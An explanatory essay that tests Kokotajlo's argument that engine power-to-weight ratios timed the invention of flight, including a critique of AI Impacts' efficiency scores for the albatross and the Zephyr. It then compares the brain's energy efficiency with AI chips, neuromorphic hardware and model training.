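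Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, published tables of the lift from curved wings in 1889, and from 1891 he made some 2,000 glides, the longest about 250 metres. He steered by shifting his body weight, which works only for a small craft in gentle air. In August 1896 a gust stalled his glider, and the fall killed him. In five years he had spent only about five hours in the air, too little to learn much about control.

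Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-driven model about a kilometre in 1896. His full-sized machine had the best engine of its time, a 52-horsepower petrol engine that weighed a little over 90 kilograms with its cooling water. He launched it by catapult from a houseboat in October and December 1903, and both times it fell straight into the Potomac River. Historians disagree about whether the launcher snagged it or the frame was too weak. Either way, the pilot had never practised on a glider, and the machine had no good way of correcting a roll.

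Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Ohio, worked in the opposite order, starting with control and leaving the engine until last. Twisting the wings raised one side and lowered the other, a forward surface pitched the nose up or down, and by 1902 a movable rudder kept turns from becoming spins. Their 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they expected, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested around 200 model wings. They found that a constant in the standard lift formula, which engineers had used for over a century, was about 50 per cent too high, and that long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones. In 1902 they made about a thousand glides in a new glider.

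The Wrights calculated the power they needed only after this, and found that about 8 horsepower would be enough. No manufacturer would supply a suitable engine, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in six weeks. It gave 12 horsepower and weighed about 82 kilograms. On 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second crash, the brothers made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

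### Kokotajlo's argument from engines

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this history to attack a common kind of argument about AI. He imagines two debates between characters called Shorty and Longs. In the one set today, Shorty claims that engineers can build human-level AI soon after they can afford to train a neural network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. Longs objects that brains learn by different rules, repair themselves and learn from less data, that nobody knows what the key variables are, and that evolution needed billions of generations. In the debate set in the late 1800s, Shorty claims that people will fly soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs objects on the same grounds, saying that birds flap, regrow their feathers and soar for hours by means that nobody understands, and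 that evolution took billions of generations to produce them.

Kokotajlo then checks the second Shorty's argument against data. With a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, he plotted the power-to-weight ratio of engines against the year they appeared and marked the ratio for bird muscle. The engines' ratio rose over time, and powered flight came at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. He had guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he looked up any figures. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not in which decade.

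The data have gaps, most of which Nanjajjar lists. He could not find power or weight figures for many engines. Many of the steam points use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The bar for bird muscle comes from one species, though he argues that doubling or halving it would make little difference.

He gives two reasons why the pattern might hold in other fields. The first is that brute force makes workable designs easier to find. A very powerful engine lets crude and wasteful designs work, though it does not rescue a bad one such as Leonardo's. He expects larger networks and longer training to do the same for AI.

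His other reason is that evolution produces intricate, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes. Even if a plain network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI, human brains would still look as they do, because a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, restrict movement and make birth harder. A childhood ten times longer would also give predators more chances. Selection tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so clever refinements take little extra searching. Instincts that steer an animal towards breeding would also add complexity without adding ability, and evolved structures are generally hard for people to understand, as birds were in 1900. The complexity of the brain is therefore almost no evidence that AI will be difficult. A heavily refined trait can have a crude substitute that engineers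 find much sooner.

Kokotajlo allows that some differences between brains and machines may matter, but says that anyone who points to a property of brains has to argue that AI needs it and that engineers will not work it out soon after the machines are large enough. He thinks there is a respectable case for data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, though it did not persuade him. He adds that in 1895 someone could have made an equally plausible case about energy efficiency or flight control, and would have been wrong about both, because aeroplanes did not need a bird's efficiency and control proved easier than it looked.

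### Testing the argument against the history

A short calculation explains why bird muscle was a sensible bar. An aircraft of mass *m* flying level at speed *v* needs an engine power of

*P* = *m* × *g* × *v* / (*η* × *L/D*)

where *g* is the strength of gravity, *L/D* is the lift-to-drag ratio, and *η* is the share of the engine's output that becomes useful thrust. The Wright Flyer weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and flew at about 14 metres per second through the air, so *m* × *g* × *v* was about 47 kilowatts. Its engine gave about 9, which means that *η* × *L/D* had to be at least 5. The engine made up about a quarter of the total weight, and flight muscles usually make up between a sixth and a quarter of a bird's. A machine with a bird's proportions, flying at a bird's speed with a similar product of *η* and *L/D*, needs an engine about as good as a bird's muscle.

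But by the same formula, better wings and propellers reduce the engine power needed. If the Wrights' wings and propellers had been half as good, they would have needed 24 horsepower from an engine of the same weight, so their wind tunnel helped them as much as doubling the engine's power would have. In 1979, a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross, an aircraft of plastic film and carbon-fibre tubes, across the English Channel. It flew on roughly a tenth of the Flyer's power per kilogram, using human muscle, whose power per kilogram Kokotajlo puts about an order of magnitude below that of a bird's. Flight therefore did not strictly require matching birds' power per kilogram, although doing without it took materials from the 1970s.

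A good engine was not enough either. Langley's engine had more than three times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights', but his machine crashed. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim ran a steam-driven aircraft weighing about 3.6 tonnes along a track in Kent. It produced enough lift to break the rails meant to hold it down, but he had no means of controlling it in free flight. Kokotajlo's own example of brute force also lacks control. He suggested that with engines a hundred times more powerful, a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity could be made to fly with hardly any insight. It would tip over however powerful its engines were. The thrust tilts along with the craft, so hanging the weight low does nothing to right it, as he has since conceded.

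The best evidence for the claim that engines determined the decade in which people first flew comes from France. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in a box-kite aeroplane that weighed about as much as the Wrights' Flyer. Its 50-horsepower engine was four times as powerful as theirs, and its design owed little to them, since they did not fly in public until 1908. European pilots were still making flat, skidding turns then, and they learned to bank properly after watching Wilbur Wright fly near Le Mans that summer. Without the Wrights, people would probably have flown about three years later and steered badly for a few years more.

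Besides an engine, Santos-Dumont had Cayley's fixed wing, the box kite and everything experimenters had published since Lilienthal, so his flight does not show that engines alone solved the problem. Engines, aerodynamic data and light construction improved together in the 1890s, and we cannot tell from a single invention how much each contributed. Control was also an obstacle, but the Wrights solved it in about three years once they took it seriously. Cayley had the right layout a century before anyone flew, so a suitable engine does seem to have taken the longest to arrive.

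Generalising from flight to other inventions is riskier. People remember flight as the classic case of experts doubting something that then happened, so it appeals to anyone who expects a breakthrough. Fusion power suggests the opposite lesson. Physicists have known since the 1950s that it depends on temperature, density and how long the fuel stays confined, and they have improved all three enormously, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity. Fusion has no biological counterpart. Self-copying machines do, but nobody has identified a single quantity that would make them easy to build once it was large enough. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and says he would like someone to study many cases with an obvious biological analogue. We know in hindsight which variable mattered for flight, but he leaves open why size and training time should be the key variables for intelligence.

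### Comparing efficiency

The gap between engineers and evolution also depends on how efficiently aircraft fly. In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, first compared animals and machines by mass times distance per unit of energy. The wandering albatross scored 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule, and the best machine, the Boeing 747-400, scored 0.39 to 0.83. AI Impacts concluded that evolution beat engineers by a factor of two to eight. In 2022 it added the Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar aeroplane that scored 111.7, about fifty times the albatross's average, and changed its verdict to "engineers beat evolution".

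The physics of level flight gives a way to check these scores. Lift has to equal the weight, *m* × *g*, and drag is the weight divided by *L/D*. The work of flying a distance *d* is drag times distance. Dividing by *η*, which must now include the engine's own losses as well as the propeller's, gives the energy used. Rearranged, this is

*m* × *d* / *E* = *η* × *L/D* / *g*

The left side is the AI Impacts score. Apart from a factor of *g*, it is the inverse of what engineers call the cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance travelled.

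The predicted score for the 747 is about 0.68, which falls within the published range. This uses a lift-to-drag ratio (*L/D*) of 20 and an engine efficiency of about a third. An airliner with an *L/D* of 20, the example in the University of British Columbia (UBC) teaching page *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, glides 20 metres for every metre it drops. The engine efficiency comes from a companion page, UBC's *Air Transport*. *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) gets the published range by dividing the aircraft's weight by its fuel use of 10.77 kilograms per kilometre, first at empty weight and then at maximum take-off weight. A real flight falls between those two weights.

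The Zephyr's score of 111.7 cannot be right, because it would need *η* × *L/D* to be about 1,100. Even with no losses, *L/D* would have to be 1,100, and the best gliders ever built reach about 70. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) multiplies 24 kilograms of batteries by 435 watt-hours per kilogram to get 37.6 megajoules, then divides the 56,000-kilometre flight by that single charge, although the aircraft recharged its batteries from the sun every day. The page also gives the flight's length as 26 days, which was the previous record. The flight lasted 64 days, according to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022).

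If the Zephyr used one full charge each night, its score drops by a factor of 64, to about 1.7, and counting the solar power that drove the propellers by day would lower it further. *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft* (Bierig, Nikodem and Rothe, 2024) works through an example aircraft of this type. Its drag figures imply an *L/D* of about 27, and the combined efficiency of its motor, wiring and propeller is 0.57. The formula then gives a similar score, about 1.6 kilogram-metres per joule of electricity.

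| Flier | Energy counted | Score (kg·m/J) | *η* × *L/D* implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | Food, but not wind | 1.4–3.0 | 14–29 |
| Monarch butterfly | Food, but not wind | 0.065–0.36 | 0.6–3.5 |
| Wright Flyer | Fuel | 0.022–0.061 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Boeing 747-400 | Fuel | 0.39–0.83 | 4–8 |
| Zephyr, as published | One battery charge | 111.7 | about 1,100 |
| Zephyr, one charge a night | 64 battery charges | about 1.7 | about 17 |
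| Example solar aircraft | Electricity reaching the motors | about 1.6 | about 15 |

The albatross's score is suspicious too. An albatross has an *L/D* of a little over 20, and muscle turns perhaps a quarter of food energy into work, so the formula gives a flapping albatross only about 0.5. Its published score is three to six times that. Fernandez's *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020) calculates the score from the birds' measured metabolism in flight, about 50 watts, and an average ground speed of 12 metres per second. Birds can travel that fast on so little food because the wind supplies most of the energy. They climb and dive repeatedly between the slow air near the waves and the faster air above, gaining speed each time. *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* (Maywar, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) says the motion of the air "profoundly"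 affects the energy needed for flight. AI Impacts deliberately did not count energy gained from the wind for any flier, just as it did not count the Zephyr's sunlight.

The winner therefore depends on what we count as energy. If we count fuel but not wind energy, the albatross beats the 747. Without the wind's help, the albatross falls within the 747's range. If we count all the sunlight that lands on the solar cells, which convert about 28 per cent of it, the example solar aircraft falls to about 0.4, also within that range. The engineering gap on this measure is small in either direction, and neither published verdict holds up well.

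The update cut the animals' lead in distance per unit of energy from between 3,000 and 20,000 times to about 200 times, again because of the Zephyr. But if a battery charge is counted for each night, the Zephyr flies only about 23 metres per kilojoule. A model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol flew 32 metres per kilojoule, and the monarch butterfly flies 100,000 to 600,000. Counting the charges therefore restores the original gap, which exists mostly because a monarch weighs only about half a gram.

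### What animals still do better

Aircraft clearly surpass flying animals in size and speed. The heaviest pterosaurs weighed perhaps a quarter of a tonne, while a fully loaded 747 weighs nearly 400 tonnes. Animals are still better at staying up without outside help, landing almost anywhere, and flying at very small sizes.

AALTO, the Airbus subsidiary that builds the Zephyr, reports in *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) that the aircraft's record flight lasted 67 days and ended on 28 April 2025. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the aircraft had to ditch in the Indian Ocean and that the company has yet to reach its target of 200 days. Some common swifts spend about ten months of the year almost entirely in the air, catching food as they fly. A swift can also land on the rim of a nest hole, while an aeroplane needs a runway and a drone that can hover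 down onto a flat surface still has trouble landing on a swaying twig.

Flight is harder at insect scale for several reasons. A tiny body has so little inertia that it tips over within a fraction of a second, so the controller has to correct it hundreds of times a second. Beating wings shed swirls of air that are hard to predict. Small assembly errors change the forces a wing produces, and a light breeze or the pull of a power cable can throw the robot off course. *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) presents a controller that compensates for assembly errors by adjusting its model of the robot in flight. The paper describes its 95-milligram machine as the only insect-scale robot that effectively controls all six ways a body can move, three directions of travel and three of rotation, while flying at high performance.

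On agility alone, robots have nearly caught up with insects. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2025) describes a 750-milligram robot built at MIT with four wing units, each driven by a soft artificial muscle that beats 330 times a second. It reached 197 centimetres per second and accelerated at 11.7 metres per second squared, slightly more than the 10 or so that insects reach in sharp turns. It did ten somersaults in 11 seconds and stayed within 5 centimetres of its path, on average, in a wind of 160 centimetres per second. The team wrote a controller that plans each manoeuvre within the hardware's limits, but it runs too slowly for flight, so they trained a small neural network to imitate it. The network chooses each command in microseconds.

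Six external cameras tracked the robot, a separate computer steered it, and cables powered it. A fly carries its own sensors, control system and power supply. It senses rotation with small vibrating organs behind its wings, finds the horizon with simple eyes on top of its head, and processes these signals with about 140,000 neurons.

In *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot*, Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) moved part of the equipment on board. They made the muscles 50 per cent longer, which raised the lift by 46 per cent and let the robot carry 244 milligrams of electronics: a motion sensor, a distance sensor, a small camera that tracks movement over the ground, and a processor. The robot weighs 1.29 grams, while the smallest earlier drone that could sense and compute for itself weighed 18 grams. It can hover for 12 seconds with an average sideways error of 3 to 4 centimetres,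 though its estimate of its own position drifts. In a 30-second flight away from the laboratory's tracking cameras, it went round obstacles and landed on a sunflower, but a person chose the route with a joystick, and the robot cannot yet recognise an obstacle or a flower.

Insects also survive bad landings and collisions. Wenzhong Yan of the University of California, Davis, and his collaborators have built a butterfly-sized robot with a soft muscle and flexible wings that recovers from collisions and even crushing (Owens, 2026, *Built to Take a Hit*). This resilience brings such robots closer to flying outdoors, but they are still laboratory machines.

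Power is the largest remaining gap. The sunflower robot is still wired to an outside power supply, according to Discover Magazine's *Bumblebee-Sized Robot Uses Its Own "Brain" to Fly*. *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle* describes a predecessor, the RoboBee X-Wing, that flew without wires in 2019. It weighed 259 milligrams including its solar cells, but it needed light three times as strong as sunlight and carried no sensors or controller.

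By a rough estimate, a battery could keep the sunflower robot hovering for about two minutes. At full power the robot lifts 1.9 times its weight, and earlier experiments suggest that it needs to be able to lift at least 1.3 times its weight to steer accurately, which leaves about 0.6 grams for a battery. A good lithium battery of that weight would hold about 430 joules. In a hover, the robot's muscles use 2.04 watts and its electronics 0.12, so the battery would last a little over three minutes if it added no weight, and about two once its weight is included. The circuits needed to step the voltage up to the nearly 2,000 volts that the muscles use would shorten the flight further. A hovering honeybee uses perhaps a third as much power for its weight, and the sugar it burns stores more than twenty times as much energy per gram as the battery.

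Kokotajlo's argument relies on engineers being able to overcome a difficulty by using a bigger engine. The Wrights could do this within limits, and the builders of the 747 could do it almost without limit. A one-gram robot needs the efficiency that large aircraft could do without, because a bigger engine makes the robot heavier. Engineers have worked on flight at this size for more than a decade and still find it difficult, although animal flight first evolved at this size, over 300 million years ago.

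## How far are computers from the brain's energy efficiency?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most laptops use. NVIDIA's H100, a chip launched in 2022 and widely used by AI companies, draws up to 700 watts by itself. To compare their efficiency, we also need to know how much work each does with that energy. Physiologists can measure the brain's energy use fairly well, but it is harder to say how much computing the brain does.

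### Where the 20 watts go

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight and uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*. Much of that energy goes on signalling. A neuron keeps sodium outside its membrane and potassium inside, which leaves it charged like a battery. To signal, it opens channels that let sodium in. This creates a pulse of voltage, called a spike, that travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike triggers the release of a chemical messenger, which opens channels that let sodium into the next neuron. Pumps then push all the sodium out again. They run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and each spike uses around 120 million molecules of it.

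Physiologists disagree about exactly how the brain's energy use is divided. Attwell and Laughlin's early budget for rat cortex, which assumed that neurons fire four times a second, assigned 47 per cent to spikes, 34 per cent to currents in the receiving neurons, 13 per cent to keeping cells charged at rest, and 6 per cent to recycling chemical messengers and handling calcium. According to the review *Synapses*, they based the cost of a spike on the giant nerve fibres of squid, which waste more sodium than ours. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum. A later budget in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives spikes about 20 per cent and their effects on receiving neurons 50 per cent, but leaves out the cells' upkeep.

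Upkeep includes tasks such as rebuilding cells' internal scaffolding. Researchers can measure it by blocking the sodium pumps, which stops all signalling, and seeing how much energy the brain still uses. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* reports about 45 per cent. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites work that puts upkeep at 20 per cent of the total. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* assigns 80 per cent of the brain's energy to synapses, which is hard to reconcile with the 45 per cent figure. If only signalling counts as computing, these upkeep figures leave 11 to 16 watts for it. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing the brain does.

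### Estimating the brain's computing rate

The usual way to estimate the brain's computing rate is to multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each one receives per second and the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce the effect of one spike. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, assumes 100 trillion synapses, 1 to 100 spikes per second at each, and about one operation per spike. This gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, the range people usually quote.

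Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and reached a wider range. He uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses but only 0.1 to 1 spike per second, because firing uses a lot of energy. He cites Lennie's 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Physiologists have since found that spikes use less energy than they had thought, so the true limit may be higher, but an average of 100 spikes per second is impossible. The top of the usual range therefore has to come from more synapses or more computation per spike.

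The number of operations needed to model each spike is uncertain because nobody knows how much detail matters. In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts 40 operations to reproduce how the current rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith allows up to 100, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the whole brain.

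A simulation of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. A simple model takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations per second for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the separate ion currents, takes about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Researchers have trained artificial neural networks to imitate single neurons, and some of these need 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ operations per second for each neuron, which would raise the total to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹.

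Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would suffice, and the minimum could be much lower. He compares the exercise to asking how many bricks would do the work of an old steel bridge, when fewer might be enough to span the river.

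### Energy per operation

If the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second on 20 watts, it uses between 2×10⁻¹³ and 2×10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100 does up to 1.4×10¹² operations per second per watt on 16-bit numbers, or about 7×10⁻¹³ joules per operation. On these figures, the brain is 3.5 to 350 times as efficient as the H100.

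Newer chips do better. NVIDIA lists its 2026 data-centre chip, Rubin, at 4×10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 17.5×10¹⁵ on 8-bit ones. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, based on pre-launch guidance. NVIDIA also says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the site's other equipment. The 8-bit figures make for a fairer comparison with the brain, because Carlsmith judges 8 bits precise enough for a synapse.

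| Chip and number format | Power counted | Joules per operation | Energy relative to a brain at 10¹⁴ / 10¹⁵ / 10¹⁶ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | Chip, 700 W | 7×10⁻¹³ | 3.5 / 35 / 350 times |
| Rubin, 16-bit | Chip, 1.8 kW | 4.5×10⁻¹³ | 2.3 / 23 / 230 times |
| Rubin, 8-bit | Chip, 1.8 kW | 1.0×10⁻¹³ | 0.5 / 5 / 50 times |
| Rubin, 8-bit | Share of site, 2.5 kW | 1.4×10⁻¹³ | 0.7 / 7 / 70 times |

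Rubin already does 8-bit arithmetic more efficiently than the brain if the lowest of the usual estimates for the brain is right. If the middle estimate is right, Rubin uses about five times as much energy. If efficiency kept improving by 40 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, engineers would close a fivefold gap in about five years and a fiftyfold gap in about twelve. The Rubin figures assume peak speed, but real programs keep a chip's arithmetic units busy only part of the time.

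A spike at a synapse is also probably not the same kind of thing as an operation on a chip. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that anyone can measure a chip's operations per second from outside, by giving it pairs of numbers and counting the answers. A person takes minutes to multiply two long decimals, which is under 0.008 operations per second. At 20 watts, that is at least 2,500 joules per multiplication, more than 10¹⁶ times what Rubin uses.

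The mismatch can also favour the brain. A synapse stores its own strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, while a chip needs separate operations to do this. But the large amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron in detail is weak evidence that the neuron does a lot of useful computing. Simulating the circuits of a pocket calculator also takes far more arithmetic than the calculator performs.

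### The cost of fetching data

Computers generally keep data in one place and do arithmetic in another, so they use energy moving numbers back and forth. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that sending one bit along a millimetre of wire takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, which matches measurements on real chips. The memory of a large AI chip is about 3 centimetres from its processor. Fetching one 8-bit number over that distance takes about 2.4×10⁻¹¹ joules, about 240 times the energy Rubin uses for arithmetic on it.

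Chips save energy by reusing each number many times after fetching it from memory. Rubin's memory can deliver 19.2 terabytes per second, or one byte for about every 900 operations at full speed. Operators achieve this reuse by running many people's requests through the same network at once. A brain handles one stream of thought and cannot share its synapses this way, but it has little need to fetch synapse strengths because each synapse stores its own where the brain uses it.

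The difference becomes large if a computer runs only one brain-sized network. Erdil estimates that the network needs 100 terabytes of memory, one byte for each synapse. A Rubin chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the network takes about 350 chips. Together they draw 630 kilowatts, more than 30,000 times the brain's power. They could do about 6×10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for 6,000 brains if each needs 10¹⁵. If they ran 6,000 copies of the network at once without losses, each copy would use about 100 watts. Cannell similarly calculated that about 1,000 chips from 2021 would be needed to hold one network, and that they could run 1,000 copies of it.

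Putting memory next to the processor helps with speed but limits capacity. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* describes a companion chip, the Groq 3, that reads 150 terabytes per second from on-chip memory, or one byte for every eight operations. The chip holds only 500 megabytes, so storing a brain-sized network would take 200,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index of chips for running AI models, introduced in 2026, that also covers memory and communication between chips because arithmetic speed captures so little of this.

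### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain, with memory spread among many small processing cores. Most of these chips send spikes between artificial neurons, so inactive parts use little power. In 2014, IBM's TrueNorth, which has a million such neurons, detected people and vehicles in live video using 63 milliwatts. Each synaptic event took about 26 trillionths of a joule, at least 130 times the usual estimates for the brain. TrueNorth saved energy mainly because few of its neurons were active at any moment.

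Results on other tasks vary widely. When the Canadian company Applied Brain Research tested recognition of a spoken phrase in 2018, Intel's Loihi chip used about a hundred times less energy per decision than a graphics chip and about five times less than a low-power chip made for neural networks. The graphics chip had to process one recording at a time, which is its least efficient way of working. A 2021 survey by Intel's own researchers found large savings on problems that suit spiking networks, such as those where the timing of signals matters, but "modest if any benefit" on conventional networks that pass data straight through.

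Larger systems have not come close to a brain's efficiency. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. That is about one seventy-fifth of the brain's neurons and up to 130 times its power, though part of the difference is because Hala Point can run faster than a brain. Intel reports more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, slightly better than Rubin's peak, but measured this on a network with nine in ten connections removed.

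Language models are a harder test because they need so much memory. In 2025 researchers ran one with 370 million parameters (the numbers a model learns) on Loihi 2, using about half the energy of a comparable conventional model on a small graphics chip. IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside the processors but doesn't use spikes. In 2024 a server with 16 NorthPole chips ran a 3-billion-parameter model at 28,356 tokens, or word fragments, per second on 672 watts. IBM says the server produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as the graphics chip closest to it in speed. So far the largest savings on language models have come from moving memory closer to the processors, and it is unclear how much spikes add.

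IBM's NorthPole chip used about 0.024 joules per token when running a small language model. The brain of a person talking at 150 words a minute uses about 8 joules per word. The chip therefore uses hundreds of times less energy per word, though a model that small writes far worse than most people talk.

### Energy per task

Comparing the energy used per finished task avoids having to define an operation. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. That is 864 joules, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. The same year, researchers at the University of Michigan measured Meta's openly available Llama models for MIT Technology Review. With an allowance for cooling and other equipment, the smallest model used about 114 joules per response and the largest about 6,700. A brain uses those amounts in about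 6 seconds and 6 minutes, respectively.

Suppose the prompt asks for a page of text that would take a person ten minutes to write, and that the two versions are equally good. The winner depends on which energy we count:

| What we count | Person, ten minutes | Median Gemini prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body at 100 W, against the whole service | 60,000 J | 864 J |
| Whole brain, against the whole service | 12,000 J | 864 J |
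| Extra brain energy used by the task, against the whole service | At most 600 J | 864 J |
| Extra brain energy used by the task, against active AI chips only | At most 600 J | 360 J |

The extra energy is so small because the brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as it does during a task. *The restless brain* reports that a task often adds less than 5 per cent, or 1 watt. A person's brain has to stay on all day whether or not there is anything to write, so the extra energy is the right measure for someone deciding how to spend the next ten minutes. However, it leaves out most of the energy needed to have a writer available. The last row uses Google's narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours.

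Longer tasks take more energy for both brains and computers. NVIDIA says that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use up to 15 times as many tokens as earlier applications. At the Gemini rate, that would take about 13,000 joules, or eleven minutes of brain energy, so an agent that did a person's afternoon of work would still use less energy than the person's brain. This estimate assumes that each token uses as much energy as in an ordinary prompt, and a large model working through long documents may use several times more.

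A machine can be worth running even if it wastes energy, as Kokotajlo argued from the history of flight. A computer that used 500 times as much power as a brain would draw 10 kilowatts, which would cost about a dollar an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Energy to train a model and to raise a person

By the age of 30, a human brain has used about 5.3 megawatt-hours. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of H100 GPU time. At 700 watts per GPU, that is 21.6 gigawatt-hours, about 4,000 times as much.

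Three factors explain most of this gap. Meta puts the training at 3.8×10²⁵ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ in 30 years, so the model needed nearly 40 times as many. Each operation took about 35 times as much energy even at the chip's peak speed, and the chips averaged only about a third of that speed, which adds a factor of about three. Multiplied together, the three factors give roughly 4,000. The brain's advantage in training therefore comes as much from needing fewer operations, and far less data, as from using less energy for each operation.

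The gap depends heavily on the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours. That is about 2 gigawatt-hours, or about 370 times the energy a 30-year-old's brain has used. In 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, about 20 times the brain's total.

The comparison also depends on what is counted, because a brain needs a body and a society to develop. A body running at 100 watts uses 26 megawatt-hours in 30 years. The average American uses about 80 megawatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, or 2.4 gigawatt-hours by the age of 30, slightly more than V3's chips used. By that measure, raising a person takes as much energy as training a good model, although the person's total includes car journeys and home heating as well as education.

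Copying changes the comparison more than any of these adjustments. Developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If more than about 4,000 people use the largest Llama model in place of another trained brain, its training energy per user is lower than the energy used to train a brain.

Some writers count evolution as part of the brain's training. Erdil objects that the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, less than a gigabyte of information, so it cannot specify the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. He argues that evolution designed the learning system and each brain trains itself during its lifetime. On this view, evolution is more like the decades of research behind today's models, which nobody includes in the models' training energy either.

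Developers have mostly used better chips to train larger models. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, as of 2025 the power needed to train the leading models was doubling every year, while efficiency was improving by only 40 per cent a year. Training has therefore been moving further from the brain's energy use, even as each operation takes less energy.

### Is the brain near the limits of physics?

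Whether engineers can far surpass the brain's energy efficiency depends partly on how close the brain already is to the physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. This is because erasure turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the lost disorder to appear elsewhere. At body temperature the limit is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

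An 8-bit multiplication that discards its two inputs erases 16 bits, so it needs at least 5×10⁻²⁰ joules. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second uses about 400,000 times that much energy on each. Across the usual range of estimates for the brain's operations per second, the ratio is between 40,000 and 4 million. This fits a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues, quoted by Carlsmith, that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than it could be.

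Cannell disputes this. He argues that Landauer's bound applies only to a bit too unreliable to be useful, and that a reliable bit needs about 50 times more energy. A synapse also represents strength as an amount of charge, and a count of *N* particles fluctuates randomly by about √*N*. Distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit value therefore takes at least 256², or about 65,000, particles. Cannell uses 100,000 and gets a minimum of about 10⁻¹⁵ joules for each synaptic event, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain. He adds about 1 watt for wiring, assuming that a signal uses as much energy as a reliable bit for each nanometre it travels. He takes the brain's actual use to be about 10 watts, and concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

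*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects each of these steps. A reliable bit does take more energy to store, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A computer doesn't have to represent numbers as amounts of charge, and the minimum energy for a digital multiplication is thousands of times lower than Cannell's figure. Moving information has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

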